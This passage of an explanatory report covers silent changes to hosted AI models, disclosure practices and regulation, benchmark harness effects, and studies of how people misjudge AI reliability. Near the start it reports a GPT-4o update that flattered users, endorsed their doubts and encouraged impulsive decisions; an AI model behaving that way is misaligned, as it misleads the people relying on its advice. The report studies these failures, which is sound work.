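OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. According to the company, the update finished rolling out on 25 April, and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, so the problem could reach most of its users. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

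OpenAI's standard evaluations had not revealed the problem, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The company recognised the scale of the problem only after release, from users' reactions and its own monitoring. Average user satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the update was safe, because a person who enjoys a compliment may rate an answer highly even if the advice is bad.

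A change in the systems that run a model can also lower its reliability while the model stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic on three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another corrupted the way some servers chose words, which could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a bug in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips.

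According to Anthropic's report, published in September 2025, the routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A change in how the company distributed traffic made it worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished most of the rollout by the middle of the month.

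Anthropic found the faults through users' complaints. Its evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look inconsistent. An average over all requests would have hidden much of the harm, because it was concentrated among some users.

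### A small test of Claude versions in 2026

Chishti and colleagues also tested for changes themselves by running 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The prompts covered login and password functions, data checking, and output in fixed data formats such as JSON. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand through Claude's website.

The models handled login functions and database queries consistently but varied more when they had to produce JSON. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in information that the prompt had not requested. When a prompt lacked necessary data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while several newer models returned an empty result because of security concerns. Either response could be right, depending on the application, but a program written to expect the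 first might break on the second.

These results show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens. There were only twenty-five prompts, and the researchers wrote them with likely failures in mind. Some comparisons are between models of different sizes, which a customer would normally choose between deliberately.

The researchers also report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. They take this as a sign that Anthropic had silently changed something, but chance could easily explain it. Some responses to identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, and if a function has a 90% chance of passing, a pass followed by a failure will happen 9% of the time even if nothing has changed. The researchers could not check which explanation was right because Claude's website does not identify the exact version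 behind each answer.

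## How often hosted models change without notice

Chishti and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had changed Sonnet 4 or chance had produced a worse function. To separate the two, a tester has to repeat the same measurement many times before and after a suspected change, and repeating a full set of test questions soon gets expensive. The developer of DailyBench, who tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

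In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper measurement and used it to monitor endpoints, the addresses to which a customer's software sends requests for a particular model. Some endpoints belong to the company that trained the model, and others to companies that host other developers' models.

### Tracking one token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives every possible token i a score z_i, which the software converts into a probability:

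P(i) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. It is 0 for a token that is certain to come next, −0.69 for one with a 50% chance and −4.6 for one with a 1% chance. Some providers return these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. They can reveal changes that the answer doesn't. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 80%, the model will usually still write it, but its log probability will be lower.

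To detect changes in a model, Chauvin and colleagues send it the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. Such a short prompt works because most changes to a model alter all its weights (the numbers it learns in training), so an update meant to improve medical answers will probably also shift the response to "x". Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only slightly better.

Identical requests still return slightly different log probabilities, even though the model computes them before randomly picking a token. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Two requests may also run on different chips. When the researchers sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each log probability fluctuated around an average.

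They therefore compare averages from two periods. If a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of tokens, the difference between the periods is

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose one token's log probability is −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52 on Monday, and −0.69, −0.70 and −0.71 on Tuesday, so the averages differ by 0.20. If nothing had changed, every way of splitting the six values into two groups of three would be equally likely. Only two of the 20 possible splits give a difference as large as 0.20 (the real one and the same split with the days swapped). The p-value is therefore 10%, which is weak evidence of a change. With ten values a day that separated as cleanly, only two of 184,756 splits would give a difference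 as large as the real one, which would be strong evidence.

To see how small a change the method could detect, the team made 290 altered versions of five fairly small open models by training them further, adding noise or deleting weights. About 91.5% of the time, comparing an altered model with the original gave a larger S than comparing the original with itself. Repeating 100 algebra questions did almost as well, at 87.8%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. But at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $332 a year with the algebra questions and 14 cents a year with the letter "x".

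### 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Because the checks cost little, the team could run them every hour on 189 endpoints at ten providers. The study ran for more than four months in 2025, but the team tracked the average endpoint for only about 12 weeks. The table adds up tracking time across all of a provider's endpoints, so ten endpoints tracked for six months would count as five years.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Tracking time (years) | Changes per endpoint per year |
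|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

On average, an endpoint changed a little less than once a year. The rates for individual providers are rough. Crusoe's, for example, is based on a single change. OpenAI's rate of zero is more informative, because its endpoints would have had about six changes at the average rate. Luck probably doesn't explain why the researchers found none.

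Almost all the suspected changes, 34 of 37, affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chauvin and colleagues note that users might expect such models to be especially stable. Open-weight models also accounted for most of the tracking time, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in 11.3 years of tracking, or 0.27 a year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or 1.1 a year. A hosting company can change how an open-weight model behaves by running the same weights in a different form or with different software.

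The team had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Without confirmation from the providers, the researchers could not check whether their detections were correct, so they replaced the permutation test with a much stricter rule for the field study. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The count of 37 therefore leaves out many of the small changes the method could detect in the laboratory. It also includes at least one probably superficial change, at Chutes, where the tokens appeared as different text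 but their probabilities stayed the same.

The method is also poor at catching faults that affect few requests. A routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, so a day of hourly checks would most likely have missed it. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities.

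The study did not test the models on any task, which is its biggest gap for anyone who relies on a reliability rating. An endpoint may have become better or worse at coding, or just replaced old errors with new ones. The 37 detections are good evidence that hosted models change while their names stay the same, but they don't show how often a rating becomes wrong.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by Chauvin and other researchers, describes a later method that covers more providers and needs no log probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters how often each one appears. The researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

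### Aliases, snapshots and layers

Some changes happen because providers offer models under an alias, a name that, unlike a snapshot, may refer to a different model over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, an alias DeepSeek has offered since May 2024. The company's release notes record ten releases under that name in 19 months. Google says its automatically updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. A business that tested an alias once and kept the rating would soon be applying it to a different model.

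DeepSeek announced its changes, so Abraham and Bucknall would not call them silent. They define a silent update as a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the provider does not publicly link to a named version and date. Such a change can occur in any of three layers:

- The model layer consists of the weights. Providers can train them further or quantise them, which means storing them with less precision to save money.
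- The system layer is everything the provider puts around the model, including its standing instructions (the system prompt), safety filters, document search, tools, and the rules that send a request to one model or another.
- The surface layer is where the user meets the system. A chatbot may behave differently from the programming interface (API) to the same model, and its provider may swap models in the middle of a conversation.

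A snapshot fixes the first layer but not necessarily the other two. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so customers can get different behaviour from the same GPT-5 model. Chauvin and colleagues report that altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. Two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

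Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A customer who chooses a snapshot gains time to test its replacement but cannot keep the old version for ever.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much nine model providers tell the public about changes to their models. Their scorecard has 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total, and the providers averaged 16.4. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta scored 8. The totals combine different things, so the individual answers are more useful.

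| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Document snapshots that customers can select and keep | 5 |
| Publish a list matching each alias to its current snapshot | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Let outsiders match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

Eight of the nine publish a changelog, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in how an existing model behaves, and two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven that run both a chatbot and an API says which snapshot the chatbot is using.

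OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety results for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can select a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not state whether that is the version OpenAI tested.

Anthropic comes closest to providing the link. It names fixed versions, and in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 it says that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some figures are the highest result from several internal versions. Abraham and Bucknall still give it no credit in the last row, because an outsider has to take Anthropic's word that the model served under that name is the one it tested. That standard is stricter than the scorecard's wording, which requires only that public information let someone match the model to an evaluation. On that wording, Anthropic could arguably have earned the point.

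Six of the seven hosting companies scored three out of four on a separate set of questions. Fireworks scored two, and it also had the highest rate of suspected changes in Chauvin's study. Together AI was the only host to publish how it quantises each model. Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer who notes the code when testing a model can request exactly the same version later. These examples suggest that hosts could disclose more, at least about models they run on their own machines.

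One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but did not independently rescore the providers, so we don't know how often two careful raters would disagree. The scorecard also measures only public disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show how often it changes its models.

Outsiders who want to check for themselves may face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting independent benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to build competing products, a weaker restriction that could plausibly cover benchmarking.

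### One model, two harnesses

Changes outside the model can have very large effects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently a player solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember.

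With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing parts of them. The headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
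|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Reducing the effort from maximum to low decreased the score by 45 points with the Standard harness and by less than one point with the Provider Adapter. The effect of one setting can therefore depend heavily on another, which makes it hard to predict a system's performance from the model's name alone.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in the method that gives its models higher scores, but ARC Prize's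 own tests of Astra confirm that memory settings greatly affect scores.

Confusing the two harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

ARC Prize published and labelled both results, but a provider could change the same settings in a product without changing the snapshot's name. These games are probably an extreme case because a player has to remember what earlier moves revealed. Keeping old reasoning would matter much less for a question that a model can answer in one request.

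### Why providers change models without notice

Chauvin and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the 37 suspected changes, but could not establish which applied. Many are ordinary, such as faster software, new hardware, better behaviour and fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. Providers may also quantise a model to save money, or switch to a lighter one when traffic is heavy. These last two are more likely to trouble customers, who may be paying for a model they are not getting.

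Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist strict disclosure rules because of the cost of compliance, greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Security is also a reasonable argument against publishing every detail, since a precise description of a new safety filter could help people get around it. But it does not justify withholding the fact and date of a change, or the fact that a host has quantised a model.

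### What the EU code of practice requires

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign it to update a model's documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. Businesses that build on the model receive part of this information, and the EU's AI Office can request more. The code only encourages companies to consider making the information public.

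The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has entries for the names of all publicly available versions of a model and for evidence of its authenticity, which for a hosted model may be just the address of its endpoint. Authorities can request this evidence, but the form does not list it as information for businesses that use the model. An address would not reveal most silent updates anyway, since Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes at endpoints whose addresses had stayed the same.

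The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets further duties for companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement accompanying the same text, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each company must give the AI Office a report on its model's "systemic risks", describing the versions on the market and including the system prompt. It must update the report if a material change undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. The company must give the AI Office the updated report, with a dated list of changes, within five business days of approving the report.

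For a company's most capable models, the code also requires an update at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Abraham and Bucknall criticise such rules for using words like "material" without specifying how large a change must be. They also argue that current rules focus on the model and neglect the system around it. The second criticism is only partly fair to the EU code, which lists new tools and extra computing power as possible reasons for an update. The reports' focus on systemic risks is a more basic limitation for users. If an update made a model worse at reading contracts, the company would not have to issue a new risk report unless the change also affected those risks.

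Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers for disclosure. A large enough change in measured capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation. A smaller drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Companies would have to log any change to a component, such as the system prompt or a filter, by a deadline. Abraham and Bucknall leave the exact thresholds open and acknowledge that companies might keep a model's answers to the chosen prompts steady while its other answers drift.

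## How people predict where an AI will fail

Even if providers disclosed every change, users could not test a general-purpose model on everything they might ask it, so they would still have to judge what it can do from the few answers they had seen. A reliability rating requires users to know how reliable the model is, and whether they do depends on how good these judgements are.

### Predicting one answer from another

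*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a large online survey of these judgements. Each respondent read a test question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers did not name any model, so the responses reflect what people believe about language models in general.

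Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule people use to predict where an AI will fail. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen its answer to question x′. Subtracting the person's first estimate, b(x | f), gives the change in belief.

The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. For example, people learn little about a model's arithmetic from its right answer about a television sitcom. So the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change someone's estimate, and they used more of those pairs in the next. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

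People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the LLM's first answer was correct was right 60% of the time. People also seem to learn more from failures. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One respondent explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

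People's judgements about an AI's abilities can be predictable and still be wrong. After seeing a model answer an economics problem correctly, respondents became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked one player's position in a puzzle about a football team, then failed on an almost identical puzzle about her teammate.

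### How a better model can do worse

Suppose an event organiser needs to count the names on long guest lists. A correct count from a chatbot saves her $1 worth of time, and a wrong one costs her $19 in meals. She should use the chatbot only if she is at least 95% sure of the count, because at 95% the expected gain and loss are equal. At first she is 85% sure, so she counts the names herself. Then she sees the chatbot solve a hard integral. She reasons that any person who could do that could count a list, so her confidence rises to 98% and she starts using the chatbot. If it counts long lists correctly 70% of the time, she loses an average of $5 per list (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $19). With a weaker chatbot that counted just as badly but also failed on the integral, she would have kept counting the names herself and avoided the loss.

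Vafa and colleagues express this by letting the questions depend on the model. If h(x | f) is the share of a person's requests to model f that consist of question x, and t(x, f) is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the model's accuracy in use is

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f)

An ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so a model that answers more of them correctly always scores higher. When people choose the questions, a better model can score lower because they trust it with questions it gets wrong. The researchers prove that this can happen even if the better model correctly answers every question that the other gets right, unless the better model is always right or the other is always wrong. However, the proof assumes the worst possible choice of questions, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

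To look for them in real models, the team tested eight models on the benchmark questions and used BERT to estimate how confident people would be in each answer. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. For a single question it is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's confidence, and α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. For the event organiser, α is 19. The team then divided the total by its maximum, so that perfect predictions would score 1. The first column below shows how sure a person should be before relying on the model, which is α/(1 + α).

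| Confidence needed | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when right and wrong answers mattered equally and the worst when mistakes were penalized most heavily. This is probably because GPT-4 was right more often, so more of the answers people saw first were right. That raised their confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones.

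The result is weaker than it sounds. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca in the last row is only 0.013, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions per model. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates, and nobody used the models on the basis of them. The last row mostly measures how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, and depends very little on how many wrong answers the model gives. By this estimate, people were a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca. If GPT-4 made 20 mistakes in 100 questions and Alpaca made 60, people who trusted answers in proportion to their confidence would accept about 12 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. The evidence therefore shows that people were poor at telling which of GPT-4's answers were wrong, but not that they would have been better off with Alpaca.

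Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison with predictions about people, using 585 pairs of questions on high-school chemistry and simple logic puzzles. They told respondents that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which were which, so respondents presumably reasoned in the same way about both. That reasoning fitted people better, as respondents' confidence was a better guide to whether a person would get the next question right than to whether a model would. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this is suggestive at best. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a similar contrast with larger groups. Its participants predicted other people's choices in gambles and economic games much more accurately than they predicted GPT-4o's.

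### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People may make these mistakes because they expect AI to find the same things difficult that they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international study of school mathematics, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. People solved 67% of the problems on average and ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on problems people found hard than on problems they found easy.

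The researchers then paid 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do. For every 10-point rise in difficulty, confidence fell by about 6.6 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success rate was about 82% on both the easiest and the hardest problems, but participants overestimated it on the easiest, at about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, at about 65%.

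Difficulty also affected how much participants changed their confidence after a single result. Their revisions imply that confidence in ChatGPT's next answer would rise about 11 points more after it solved a problem that 80% of people miss than after it solved one that 10% miss. Difficulty mattered less after a failure. Confidence would fall about 5 points more if ChatGPT failed on the easier problem than if it failed on the harder one.

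This doesn't directly test the event organiser's inference from a hard task to an easy one, because participants always revised their predictions about a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided easy problems because confidence in ChatGPT on those was already close to 100% and could hardly rise. Many people may therefore trust a chatbot to count the items in a list before they have seen it do anything impressive.

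### A parenting chatbot's mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied reactions to Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Most of its answers are useful, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked. Raux (2024), in *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, registered a plan to measure how reasonable people found these misunderstandings and then test how the misunderstandings affected potential users.

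If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about whether to put the seat in the front or back of the car is useless, but a person might make the same mistake. An answer about brands of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which users asked the same question in different words. A separate group of parents had rated both answers in each pair as equally useless but one as more reasonable. The researchers showed the more reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expectant parents and the stranger ones to 454 others.

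The stranger mistakes reduced participants' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When participants chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Later, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot, so the evidence on later use is much weaker than the evidence on which link people chose.

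Dreyfuss and Raux think the participants overreacted, since two equally useless answers should count equally against the chatbot. This is reasonable if the kind of mistake reveals nothing else about the system. But a parent might suspect that a chatbot which confuses car seats with baby food will misread other questions too, and could be right even if the two answers were rated equally useful.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of this reaction. In the experiment, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The attempts included one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

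Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones. The researchers had predicted that easy errors would lower bids more, but this difference was not statistically significant. They had designed the study to detect an effect of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. On a questionnaire, easy errors did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones.

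The two studies may differ because Anthis and colleagues made the pattern easy to see. Participants went through the diagrams in order of difficulty, guessed each result before seeing it, and then received a summary. A parent who sees a chatbot give a bizarre answer has no such pattern to learn from. Anthis and colleagues point out that people readily rely on calculators, which are nothing like humans but behave predictably. If they are right, uneven competence is a smaller problem when users can learn where the AI fails.

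### No level of difficulty without errors

How hard people find a question can sometimes help predict whether an AI will fail on it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on the share of people that participants expected to fail. The researchers asked every question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

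With one exception (BLOOM on addition), the models did clearly worse as the questions became harder for people. This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, but the range of difficulty may explain much of the difference. Zhou's additions went from one digit to 100 digits, while the school problems stopped at high-school level. How hard people find a question can be a good rough guide to model performance over a wide range of difficulty but a poor one over a narrow range. Human judgements of difficulty were also useful in the more recent *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments. Models did better on the predictions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible, while the models' own stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

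Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough for the models to stop making mistakes. No LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest questions right, after allowing for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. It came closest to having a safe region on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. A cautious designer choosing a level of automation might let a machine act alone only on easy cases, but most of these models would still have made errors there.

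Newer models were also less likely to decline to answer. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which made the failure obvious. Later models, trained to follow instructions, were right more often but also gave plausible wrong answers more often.

In a second study, the researchers tested how often people would accept a wrong answer as correct. Participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. They accepted wrong answers rarely enough to count as safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Elsewhere, people often accepted wrong answers even to questions they could see were hard. Most participants were not experts, so a chemist checking answers about chemistry would probably catch more errors.

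The results about the models are now mostly out of date. The newest models tested came out in 2023, and the researchers excluded systems that use outside tools or advanced reasoning methods. A current chatbot that counts a guest list by writing and running a short program may avoid the organiser's problem. The results about people may last longer, since better models don't automatically make people better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

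### Practice and feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people correct their expectations when they can see the results. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy and half were hard, and coloured borders showed which were which. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

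In the researchers' model, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI never settles on that policy. If the AI beats people on hard problems, she concludes that it is more capable in general and gives it the easy ones too. If she never uses it, she gets no evidence that could change her mind, much like the lawyer in Gans's abstention trap.

The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. One group of 59 worked with an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers, while another 58 worked with a "black box". At the end, each participant chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

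| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for the hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

Most people in both groups found the best policy, which would solve about 14.4 of the 20 final problems. Mistakenly using the AI for everything would solve slightly fewer, about 13.2, while using people for everything would solve only 10.1.

Chance, as well as projection, may explain why some people got it wrong. Someone who divided the 30 easy problems equally would see 15 results from people and 15 from the AI. With so few results, chance would typically move the difference in success rates by about 16 points, more than the true gap of 12, so even a participant with no preconceptions could easily miss it. But chance doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, since both had the same opportunity to learn. An earlier version of the experiment,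 with 309 people, also found that fewer participants used the black box for everything. But participants in that version weren't told that the two kinds of problem were at grade-school and high-school level, and the black box did not make them more likely to find the best policy.

These participants had unusually good conditions for learning because there were only two kinds of problem, the labels were clear, and the results were immediate. Bansal's workers had similar advantages when they learned where Marvin failed. Someone who uses a chatbot for many different tasks and rarely checks the answers has much less to learn from. Gans's limit on learning suggests that even systematic testing takes longer when tasks differ in more ways. Ordinary experience may not help much. In the study by He and colleagues, people who had used AI more were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices, although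 the study doesn't show whether they had ever received feedback on such predictions.

Accurate information about performance may not be enough to change how people use AI. Participants in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) learned that language models had scored highly on the same decision tasks, and better than they had, but still showed little interest in AI help. Some may have preferred to make their own decisions, but participants also didn't believe that AI would make their decisions better or faster.

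## Developers, doctors and business owners who misjudged AI help

Most of those experiments asked people to predict answers to questions outside their own work. Programmers or doctors who use AI in their own jobs should be able to judge it better, but they can still misjudge how much it helps them, accept a wrong answer from it, or give it a task they should have kept. One mistake doesn't imply the others. For example, a lawyer who catches every error in a model's drafts may not notice that she spends longer checking them than she would writing them herself.

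### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from a randomized trial of programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

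Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. The researchers randomized 25 early tasks differently, which didn't affect the result. The developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks and had to work without AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours on average.

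The table converts the forecasts and the result into minutes, for work that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI slowed the developers down by 19%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed in.

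The measured figure comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

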